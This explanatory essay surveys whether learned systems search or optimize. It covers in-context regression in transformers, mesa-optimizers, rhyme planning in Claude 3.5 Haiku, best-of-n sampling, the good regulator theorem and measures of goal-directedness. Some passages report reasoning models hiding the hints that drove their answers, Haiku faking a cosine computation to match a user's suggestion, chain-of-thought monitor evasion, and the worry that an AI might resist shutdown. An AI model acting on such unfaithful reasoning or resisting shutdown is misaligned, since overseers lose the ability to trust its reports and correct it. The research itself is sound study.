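| Second | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Third | 2.1 | 2.25 |
| Fourth | 2.25 | 2.391 |
| Fifth | 2.325 | 2.39996 |

Newton squares the remaining error, as a fraction of the answer, instead of halving it, so it soon needs far fewer steps.

Fu and colleagues trained a separate output stage for each layer of a 12-layer transformer to read a prediction after every layer. From the third layer to the ninth, each layer improved the prediction by about as much as three iterations of Newton's method. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps of gradient descent. In a harder test, half of the directions in the data had 100 times the variance of the others. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still performed like Newton's method does after 21 iterations.

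### Why matching predictions isn't enough

All these methods end up at 2.4, so a transformer that predicts 7.2 for a load of 3 could be using any of them. Akyürek and colleagues said that their comparisons left open how the transformer computes its answers. They then trained probes to look for intermediate results, and recovered the equivalent of the student's 12 around layer 7 and of her 2.4 around layer 12. This shows that the calculation has stages, but gradient descent and the exact formula both use the 12, so finding it doesn't distinguish between them.

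Comparing layers rules out some algorithms but doesn't identify a single one. Fu and colleagues don't claim that their transformer runs Newton's method, because BFGS, another fast method, shows a similar pattern. They also mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent mimics Newton's method. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) offers an explanation for the resemblance and calls the mechanism in large language models a major open problem.

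Another way to tell algorithms apart is to compare how they fail. When von Oswald and colleagues used inputs from a wider range than in training, their single layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. Gradient descent fails on such inputs because its steps overshoot. If the student's loads were ten times as heavy, for example, each step with her step size of 0.05 would multiply the error by 49.

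Larger models fail in ways that are harder to reconcile with gradient descent. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) tested a 12-layer transformer on regression targets unlike those in training. A tenfold change of scale multiplied its mean squared error by 100 million. Gradient descent handles larger targets easily, because if every stretch is ten times as long, it reaches a w ten times as large in the same number of steps. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar "cliff" on shifted data where classical regression remains exact. So these transformers have probably learned methods partly specific to their training data, as one would expect of an amortised solution.

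The question was still open in 2026. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) presents a transformer built to approximate the exact least-squares formula, and calls the evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". Attention is good at multiplication, which suits gradient descent, but the exact formula requires division. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), notes that gradient descent in effect performs this division by repeated multiplication and addition.

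Under a selection-based definition, two transformers could make the same predictions while only one counted as an optimizer, if one ran gradient descent and the other solved the regression equation directly. Demski counts gradient descent as selection, but solving the equation involves no search. Even if a transformer does run gradient descent, a dozen layers would hardly be enough to make it search-like by Vendrov's standard.

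### A learned optimizer that needs no search

In the experiments above, researchers trained transformers specifically to solve regression problems. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) say this "forced" in-context learning. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, they instead trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence, which is closer to how developers train language models. Each sequence came from a system with its own hidden rule. In the simplest systems, the rule multiplied each state by a fixed matrix to get the next one.

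The first layer learned to pair neighbouring elements. If a sequence begins 1, 3, 9, the pairs are (1, 3) and (3, 9), which are examples for fitting the rule "multiply by 3". Later layers then improved the prediction step by step, much like an algorithm that combines gradient descent with a transformation of the data. Von Oswald and colleagues call this mechanism a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer.

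The pairing also caused a mistake when the researchers gave these transformers ordinary regression problems, which list an input, its answer, the next input and so on. The first layer also paired each answer with the next, unrelated input, and predictions briefly got worse before they improved. An exact least-squares method that uses the same pairs makes the same mistake, so this result supports the account of the pairing but doesn't establish which solver comes after it.

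The same work introduced a "mesa-layer", which solves the least-squares problem exactly in one step. A model with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer outperformed all the other models, including standard transformers with seven attention layers. If the seven-layer model is an optimizer because it improves its answer gradually, then the model with the mesa-layer is not one, even though it predicts better. But both models fit a rule to the sequence by minimizing squared error, so it seems more natural to call both optimizers, or neither.

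### Mesa-search and mesa-control

Demski had already run into this problem in 2020, when discussing agents that seemed to have learned a learning algorithm. Researchers had trained the agents on many slot-machine problems and then fixed their parameters, but the agents still did better on new machines the longer they played. Demski distinguished mesa-search, in which a learned optimizer searches internally, from mesa-control, in which it steers towards a result without searching, as a thermostat does. Mesa-controllers had sounded less dangerous to him because they don't use a model of the world to choose a strategy. But a learned learning algorithm can adapt to new situations and produce novel behaviour, and nobody had shown that it has to search to do so.

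One critic replied that the result was neither surprising nor evidence of search. Training had found a good policy, the critic argued, and any good policy for an agent that doesn't know which machine pays best has to base its choices on earlier payouts, just as an agent playing Pong has to look at the ball.

A very simple rule supports the critic. The gambler's two machines pay out on 60% and 40% of plays. Suppose she picks one at random, then stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss. Her chance of winning is 50% on the first play and 52% on every later one. Her results improve with experience, although the rule never changes and she never compares the machines.

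Demski largely agreed about the evidence but still became more worried about learned optimizers. He described a series of weather predictors to show how gradually learning can appear. The first uses the rule that rain always lasts two days. Another uses the pattern that a long wet spell makes more rain likely, so its forecasts improve during the spell. If the patterns themselves keep changing, a predictor needs something increasingly like a general learning method, but it may still be just a good model of the weather.

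This led him to distinguish learning a task from locating it. A language model that does addition after seeing three examples in its prompt probably hasn't learned addition from them, and may only have recognized a task it already knew. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found both kinds of behaviour in a small setting, where transformers predicted sequences from random processes. When there were few processes in training, the transformer's predictions matched those of a method that works out which known process produced the sequence, but when there were many, they matched those of a method that estimates the process afresh from the sequence.

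Locating a known task may be more like selection than learning a new one is. A predictor that decides which of ten known processes it is seeing has ten explicit candidates to score against the evidence. A more flexible predictor, which estimates the process from scratch, can count how often each state follows another without considering any candidates.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

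Researchers can sometimes trace how a full-sized language model handles a particular prompt, though the model probably doesn't use a single algorithm throughout. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that correspond to recognizable concepts.

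In one prompt, the first line of a couplet was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which suggests that it planned the rhyme in advance instead of choosing one at the end of the line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme. Across a larger set of poems, the line ended in the added word about 70% of the time. The planned word also affected earlier words in the line, so the model was choosing words that led to it.

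This is good evidence of planning in the sense that a future word shapes the words before it. It is weaker evidence of selection, because a program could pass both tests using only stored associations. For example, the program could always take the strongest entry in a rhyming dictionary that lists "rabbit" and "habit" under "grab it", with strengths of 0.6 and 0.4. It would choose "habit" if "rabbit" were deleted, and "green" if that word were added with a strength of 0.9.

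The couplet experiments show two candidate rhymes and the effect of one of them, but they don't show the model comparing their consequences. Showing selection would require evidence that the model assesses what kind of line each word would allow. Researchers could test this with a first line whose most obvious rhyme makes no sense in the story. If the feature for that word started out strong and weakened after the model had represented where the word would lead, that would resemble the Sokoban network, where an obstacle weakens one route and another replaces it.

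Once the model has planned the rhyme word, writing the rest of the line looks more like control. The model has an end point, and each new word has to keep it reachable. The grid driver does something similar when she heads for the station without comparing routes.

### Many answers and one scorer

In best-of-n sampling, a program asks a language model for many answers and keeps the best. This is much more clearly a form of search. A separate scorer evaluates the answers, for example by running code against tests or by using another trained model to estimate an essay's quality.

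If each answer has a 5% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 is right is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated attempts on real software problems in *Large Language Monkeys*. One attempt per problem solved 15.9% of them, while 250 attempts per problem produced at least one correct solution for 56%. These figures assume that something can recognize a correct solution, and without a reliable test, a correct solution may go unidentified.

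Yudkowsky's measure has an unusually natural baseline here, the answers the model gives without selection. If we sample 1,023 answers and keep the best, on average only about one in 1,024 of the model's answers would be better, so selection contributes about 10 bits. Doubling the number of samples adds roughly one more bit.

The whole arrangement clearly selects, and it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition if the scorer represents an explicit objective. But the model generates each sample exactly as it would if there were only one, without access to the others, and it needn't contain the objective used to choose between them.

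### Attempts on paper

Reasoning models write out candidates within a single response. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before the final answer. For example, a model asked to combine 4, 6 and 9 to make 30 may write that 6 × 4 + 9 is 33, which is too high, and then that 9 × 4 − 6 is 30, which is correct. The written reasoning, at least, is generating and testing in Newell and Simon's sense, because it has an explicit objective, two candidates and a check after each.

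There is some evidence that such text helps because of its structure. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two small language models the same reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles of this kind. One reached about 60% accuracy and the other about 30%. Before this training, the better model already tended to check its work and back out of failed attempts. After the researchers showed the weaker model examples of these habits, it improved about as much as the other. Examples with wrong final answers also worked, as long as they contained the habits.

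But a model may write text that looks like search while doing little searching. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what reasoning models write after they first reach an answer to a math problem. This further checking mostly confirmed the first answer and seldom changed it. Repeatedly confirming an answer does not compare it with alternatives. The model may still have compared alternatives before reaching its first answer, so the finding limits how much of the text counts as search without ruling search out.

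In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to solve mazes, using written records of the route-finding algorithm A* followed by the solution. The models often wrote an invalid record of the search and then gave a correct route. Other models were trained with each maze paired with a record from a different maze, and they did about as well, sometimes better. A correct answer from these models therefore doesn't prove that the written search produced it. They were small transformers trained from scratch, though, and a large reasoning model may use its text differently.

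Researchers have also found explanations that leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user asked for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, but it had worked backwards from the user's 4 to get this figure.

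A model's written attempts at a problem are most likely to be a real search when the problem is too hard to solve in a single pass. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning that rationalizes an answer from reasoning that computes it. If a problem takes more steps than one pass allows, the model has to write down intermediate results, which makes it much harder for the model to hide what it is doing. Without writing anything, a model can guess from a hint, but it would struggle to multiply two twenty-digit numbers.

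### Where does the system end?

The same language model can be part of several systems, and they get different answers to the question of whether they search.

| System | Where the candidates are | Does it search? |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, producing one token | In the activations, if anywhere | Unclear |
| The model and the text it writes | In the written attempts | Sometimes, if the checks affect the answer |
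| The model, a sampling program and a scorer | In the list of finished answers | Yes |

Whether "the model" searches depends on which row is meant. The same difficulty arose with the chess engines, since Leela's network is identical with and without tree search. But Leela's search program is separate software, whereas a reasoning model uses the same parameters to write its candidates and judge them.

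Counting only a single pass as the model, and the text as part of its surroundings, is a poor fit for reasoning models. When a model picks a token at random from several likely ones, the text is the only lasting record of the choice, and everything the model computes later depends on that record. Leaving out the text would lead us to underestimate what the model can do.

The opposite mistake is to draw the boundary so widely that it includes training, or a user who asks for five poems and keeps one. Every language model would then count as searching, just as the printed table would if we included the process that produced it. A useful boundary includes everything that, during the task in question, generates candidates, evaluates them or uses the evaluation to change the result.

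The worry about learned objectives depends most on whether the evaluation happens inside or outside the model. In best-of-n sampling, an engineer can inspect the scorer, replace it or switch it off. If a scorer gives long essays higher scores, the engineer can change it to favor short ones, and a different sample from the same model will win. When a reasoning model drops one written attempt and keeps another, the standard it applies comes from training and may differ from the one in the prompt. The engineer can read the attempts but has no separate scorer to inspect or change.

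## What behaviour can show about a system's model and its goals

An engineer who can't inspect a system's objective can still give the system tasks and watch what it does. Some researchers argue that a system that performs well enough must have a model of its surroundings. Others use a system's actions to estimate how far it is pursuing a goal.

### The good regulator theorem

The most famous argument for inferring a model from performance concerns regulators, which keep the results of a changing system steady, as a thermostat does. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, claimed to prove that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning the two have the same structure. Designers had treated modelling as optional, but Conant and Ashby concluded that it is necessary. They also concluded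 that a living brain, insofar as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment.

The proof shows much less than this. Suppose the temperature outside a house is 0, 10 or 20 °C, and a heater can warm the house by 0, 10 or 20 degrees. A controller that reads an outdoor thermometer can keep the house at 20 °C by adding 20, 10 or 0 degrees respectively. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy, or unpredictability, of the outcome, which is zero here because the house is always at 20 °C. Their theorem implies that the simplest optimal controller has one fixed setting for each outdoor temperature, rather than choosing among settings at random. They counted this mapping from temperatures to settings as a model.

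The mapping does reflect the weather, since someone who sees the heater's setting can work out the temperature outside, but the controller can't use it to predict anything. A regulator can even meet the conditions with a mapping that reflects nothing. A bottle cap does the same thing whether the bottle is standing up or lying down, and the outcome never varies because the water always stays in. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem allows a constant policy of this kind, and doesn't accept it as evidence of a model.

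Others have been harsher. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main theorem correct but trivial. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth wrote that the 1970 paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen in mathematics. He objected that the theorem doesn't require a regulator to reconstruct the values of a system's variables internally, though modelling a system usually involves this.

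Wentworth's repair relies on an information bottleneck, a limit on how much the regulator can carry forward from what it has observed. Such a limit can force someone to build a model. For example, a gambler watches 100 flips of a coin that may be biased. She will later have to bet on the next flip, and she can keep only a short note. If she knows the bet will be at even odds, she only needs to record which side came up more often, which takes one bit. If the odds could be anything, she needs the number of heads, which takes less than 7 bits, compared with 100 for the full record. She can use that number to calculate how likely the next flip is to land heads, so her note is now a model of the coin.

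Wentworth gave a fairly general condition under which the best regulator that stores nothing unnecessary has to build a model. He compared his argument to the one in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, where a similar bottleneck favours learned optimizers.

Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that do their tasks with apparently no model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) take this as a sign that the 1970 result doesn't extend far beyond its restricted setting. They prove instead that an observer can interpret any agent that performs a regulation task as having beliefs about its surroundings. This theorem makes no claim about what is inside the agent, so the observer could presumably interpret even the cart that steers by a single stored number in this way.

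### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

The gambler needs a model because she doesn't know which bet she will face. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals. Their theorem bears on an old dispute in AI, in which Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge in agents that never learn an explicit representation of it.

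The term "world model" is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) complains. People use it for video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Richens and colleagues mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They make four main assumptions:

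- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent sees the full state of the environment. It takes a goal as part of its input, and it always responds to the same history and goal with the same action.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. The goal's depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
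- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. A perfect agent has a δ of zero.

None of these assumptions is about the agent's internal workings, but a model can still follow from them. Suppose a warehouse robot meets the standard, and an experimenter wants to know how often a sticky button opens a door. It does so 70% of the time, but she can't see the door. She can only give the robot goals and ask for its first move.

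1. She chooses the transition to measure: the robot stands at the closed door, presses the button, and the door opens.
2. She gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can start with a press that doesn't count and then make ten attempts, of which at most *k* open the door. Or it can start by waiting and then make ten attempts, of which more than *k* open the door.
3. She notes whether the robot's first move is to press or to wait, which reveals the option it has chosen.
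4. She starts with *k* = 0 and raises it by one each time, until the robot switches from waiting to pressing.
5. She subtracts one half from that value of *k* and divides by ten to estimate the probability.
6. She repeats the procedure for every other combination of state, action and next state.

The chance that at most six of the ten attempts open the door is 35%, and the chance that at most seven do is 62%. A perfect robot therefore waits for every *k* up to 6 and presses from 7 onwards, so the estimate is 6.5/10, or 0.65. If the experimenter asks about 100 attempts, the robot switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. She has estimated how often an attempt opens the door without watching it, because a robot that didn't act on the right probability would have bet on the wrong option.

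### How accurate the model is

An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. If *p* is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, since each attempt involves two sub-goals (getting to the button and getting the right result) and the first move adds one. With δ = 0.1, the error for the door is at most about 0.15. A hundred attempts reduce this limit to about 0.05. For a small δ and a large *n*, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

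The bound also applies to agents that usually fail. With δ = 0.9, the robot may succeed only a tenth as often as a perfect one, but if it can do that at depth 4,201, the error is still at most about 0.03. The bound is less useful for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the bound allows an error of about 0.003 even for a perfect agent at depth 201, so the agent may know nothing useful about that transition.

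Agents that care only about the next moment are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal concerns the very next state, even a perfect agent's choices put no limit on any single transition probability. Suppose an agent presses a red button when asked to open a door at once, and a blue button when asked to keep the door shut. Both choices would be optimal whether each button opened the door 1% of the time or 99% of the time. The choices do show that red is at least as likely as blue to open the door, but this ranking doesn't give the probabilities that a model would include.

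Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their procedure, with weaker guarantees, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and measured the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum depth of the goals | After 500 steps | After 2,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
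| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Making the goals deeper than about 50 hardly helped, presumably because no procedure can recover more than the agent has learned. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the fourth assumption, but the average error was still low.

However, these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The procedure had no access to those estimates, so the experiment shows that it can find a model when an agent has one. The experiment doesn't test the more surprising claim about agents whose designers never gave them a model.

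*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. It also proves that less general agents contain enough information for someone to compute a model.

### Containing a model and using one

The robot answered "wait" for every *k* from 0 to 6 and "press" for every *k* from 7 to 10. If someone wrote those eleven answers on a card, the experimenter could recover 0.65 from the card as easily as from the robot. By this standard the card also contains a model of the door, though it can't open doors or plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

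An agent can also use a model without searching, as the cart that solves an equation does. So a system that satisfies the theorem may or may not be an optimizer under the 2019 definition. Many systems fall outside the theorem. For example, the cart with the fixed rule can pursue only one goal, so its success doesn't show that it contains a model.

Interpretability researchers usually look for a model in a network's activations, as with Sokoban. The method of Richens and colleagues needs only the agent's answers, so it would work on a system whose parameters are secret. But an agent that knows its environment well and plans badly may perform too poorly for the method to work, while a probe might still find what the agent knows.

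The model recovered from a competent agent's behaviour describes the real environment. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent instead does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. For the driver with a map of the wrong city, the procedure would recover a model of the wrong city. This version of the result assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't prove that one exists.

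The theorem also concerns new goals, not new environments. Richens and colleagues contrast it with an earlier result by Richens and Tom Everitt, which showed that an agent that adapts to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Adapting to new goals requires less knowledge. A cart that could travel to any mark on request might therefore contain an accurate model of its motor and still drive away from the mark if someone reversed the wiring.

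### Agents and devices

The experimenter at the door knew the robot's goal and worked out its model, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and a model. Someone who has only the policy has to assume something about either the model or the goal to infer the other. For example, a driver who keeps turning away from the station may have the wrong map or may not want to go there.

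An observer who is free to choose both a system's model and its goals can explain any behaviour. Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that acts purely at random. It is more useful to ask whether a goal explains the behaviour better than the alternatives do.

Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg proposed one such comparison in 2018. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes it as estimating the probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device". The agent hypothesis covers a range of utility functions, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, and allows the agent to act at random some of the time.

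Suppose a mouse starts each trial in the middle of a row of three squares, with cheese on the left or the right, and it goes to the cheese in all ten trials. An agent that wants cheese and makes the right move 90% of the time has a 35% chance of doing this. A device that turns left or right at random has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. An observer who gave the agent hypothesis a probability of only 1% before the trials would give it 78% after them.

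The result depends on which devices the observer considers. The outcomes of the ten trials are at least as likely with a device that always turns towards the smell of cheese as under the agent hypothesis. If the observer includes that device, the trials no longer favour the agent hypothesis, and the observer's conclusion depends on how probable each explanation was before the trials.

### A score for the mouse

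MacDermott and colleagues use the same example for their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. Their measure quantifies how much ascribing goals helps to predict the system's behaviour.

It requires a prediction of what a system with a certain goal would do, and the system may be bad at achieving its goal. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible, so that they assume nothing else about the system. Of these policies, they pick the one that best predicts the observed behaviour. The score is the average of

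log q − log(1/m),

where *q* is the probability that the policy gives to the action the system takes, and *m* is the number of available actions. The second term subtracts what an observer would achieve by guessing at random. If the system makes several decisions, the measure adds up their scores.

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%. The average of log q is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50 with natural logarithms. Guessing at random gives log ½, or −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19.

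| Chance of going towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The highest score, 0.69 nats, equals one bit. The counting measure also gives one bit for getting the better of two equally likely outcomes. But a mouse that moves at random scores zero here, while it would average half a bit on the counting measure.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident. They also mention that one could make the score negative for a system that does worse than chance.

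An observer who doesn't know the goal computes the measure for many possible goals and keeps the highest score, but still has to choose what the goals can be about. Suppose a robot goes left or right as its owner instructs, and she asks for each direction half the time. If the possible goals concern only where the robot ends up, it scores zero and seems to have no goal. It scores 0.69 when the possible goals include matching the instruction.

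The measure also cannot reliably distinguish a final goal from a means to it. If an agent's actions affect next week only through what they change tomorrow, the agent must score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on an agent that has to reach a goal on a grid of 40 squares while the wind pushes it towards a cliff. Making the agent act at random more often brought the scores close to zero. In another test, they enlarged the goal to make the task easier. An optimal agent's score with respect to this goal fell from 37.8 when the goal was one square to 16.8 when it was three, then rose to 18.9 when it was four. They argue that the score tends to fall because more policies do well at an easy task, which makes doing well weaker evidence of deliberate optimization.

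When a neural network searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's actions, the scores stayed between 32 and 36 for every size. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted its route better.

Even a high score for goal-directedness can mean little, because every policy that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals about other things, such as where the agent is. For the same reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

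### A table that copies the agent

Suppose an engineer replaces the mouse with a table of two entries: go left if the cheese smells as if it is on the left, and right if it smells as if it is on the right. The table scores 0.69, the same as the best mouse, because the score depends only on which actions follow which inputs.

A table can also pass the test for a model. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. If an experimenter asks eleven questions about each, a table of 22,000 first moves will give her the same probabilities as the agent it copies, although it contains no second moves and couldn't achieve any of the goals. The theorem still holds, because it assumes that the agent can achieve the goals, but the experimenter can't establish that assumption by asking only for first moves.

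A table that could pursue any goal would have to be much larger. The same environment has 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, sequences of ten target states, not counting goals that offer a choice. A system of practical size has to handle most of these by some rule. Passing varied and unpredictable tests is therefore good evidence that a system isn't using a table, but much weaker evidence that it is searching, since the rule might be an equation.

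Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, compared two programs that play noughts and crosses in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) to explain what people mean by a goal. One uses minimax, a search that finds the best move on the assumption that the opponent will also play well. The other looks up each move in a table. The two play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The program that searches then adapts, while the one that uses the table loses to almost anyone.

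Shah concluded that people call a system goal-directed to predict what it will do in new circumstances. One such prediction is the worry that an AI system would resist being switched off, since it couldn't achieve its goal once it was off.

Someone could extend the table to cover the reversed game. A board with nine squares has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, so this would not take much space. But the longer table would fail at the next rule change its maker hadn't anticipated.

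One commenter suggested that the goal was involved in making the table. Shah agreed that some goal or specification had picked out this behaviour from all possible ones, but replied that it need not be inside the system.

Another approach defines an agent by how it responds to changed circumstances. As MacDermott and colleagues describe it, Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an agent is a system that adapts its behaviour when the workings of its environment change. If someone rearranged the mouse's squares so that moving left took it to the right, an agent in this sense would switch to the opposite move, whereas a mouse following the two-entry table would move away from the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues object that whether a system counts as an agent then depends on which parts of a causal model the researcher labels as the workings of the environment, and that the definition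 doesn't allow for degrees of agency. But they concede that their own score covers only the circumstances in which someone measures it, and they suggest combining the two ideas.

### When someone understands the mechanism

Shah also considered a more sceptical explanation, that some systems seem to have goals because people don't understand how they work. People often stop calling a technique AI once they understand how it solves a problem. Until then, they can predict what the system will do only by asking what something trying to succeed would do. That understanding lets them make more detailed predictions. For example, someone who knows that OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 by playing against itself can predict that it will cope badly with tactics that never came up in those games, such as standing still to turn invisible.

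If that is the whole explanation, saying that a system has a goal describes the observer's ignorance rather than the system. Shah thought this would weaken the common AI risk argument that a very intelligent system will pursue a goal and therefore accumulate power and resources, because an observer with no better model than "it has a goal" should be very uncertain about how the system will behave in extreme situations. But if the goal predicts behaviour even in new situations, it is a fact about the system. Shah didn't think anyone would endorse the argument from ignorance once it was spelled out, but he suspected that some people relied on it.

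Learning how a system works can change one measure of goals but not the other. Suppose someone opens the mouse and finds a toy, with a smell sensor on each side wired to the wheel on the opposite side. MacDermott and colleagues' score stays at 0.69, because it compares the goal with random guessing, not with the wiring diagram. In the comparison of agents with devices, the diagram is a rival explanation, so finding it may lower the probability that the mouse is an agent. Lowering the probability seems closer to how people talk about goals, but it again raises Filan's worry that a program shouldn't stop counting as an optimizer just because someone can predict it from its source code.

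A commenter gave Shah a version of the argument about risk that doesn't depend on ignorance. In this version, some people with goals will be tempted to build machines that achieve goals better than people do, and others will then build such machines to compete. If nobody knows how to specify the machines' goals correctly by then, the result may be catastrophic. Shah agreed, but thought the argument allowed solutions other than working out how to align a goal-directed AI.

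Still, as Mikulik pointed out, a system causes harm through its behaviour. If the toy mouse takes cheese from the larder, the owner loses the cheese whether or not the toy had that goal, so the owner has reason to care about everything the toy will do, including behaviour nobody has seen yet. Replacing an agent with a lookup table would not change the harm if the table matched the agent on every input either would ever receive. If the table matches the agent only on the tested inputs, the harm could differ on others. Knowing a system's mechanism helps to predict its behaviour on those untested inputs.
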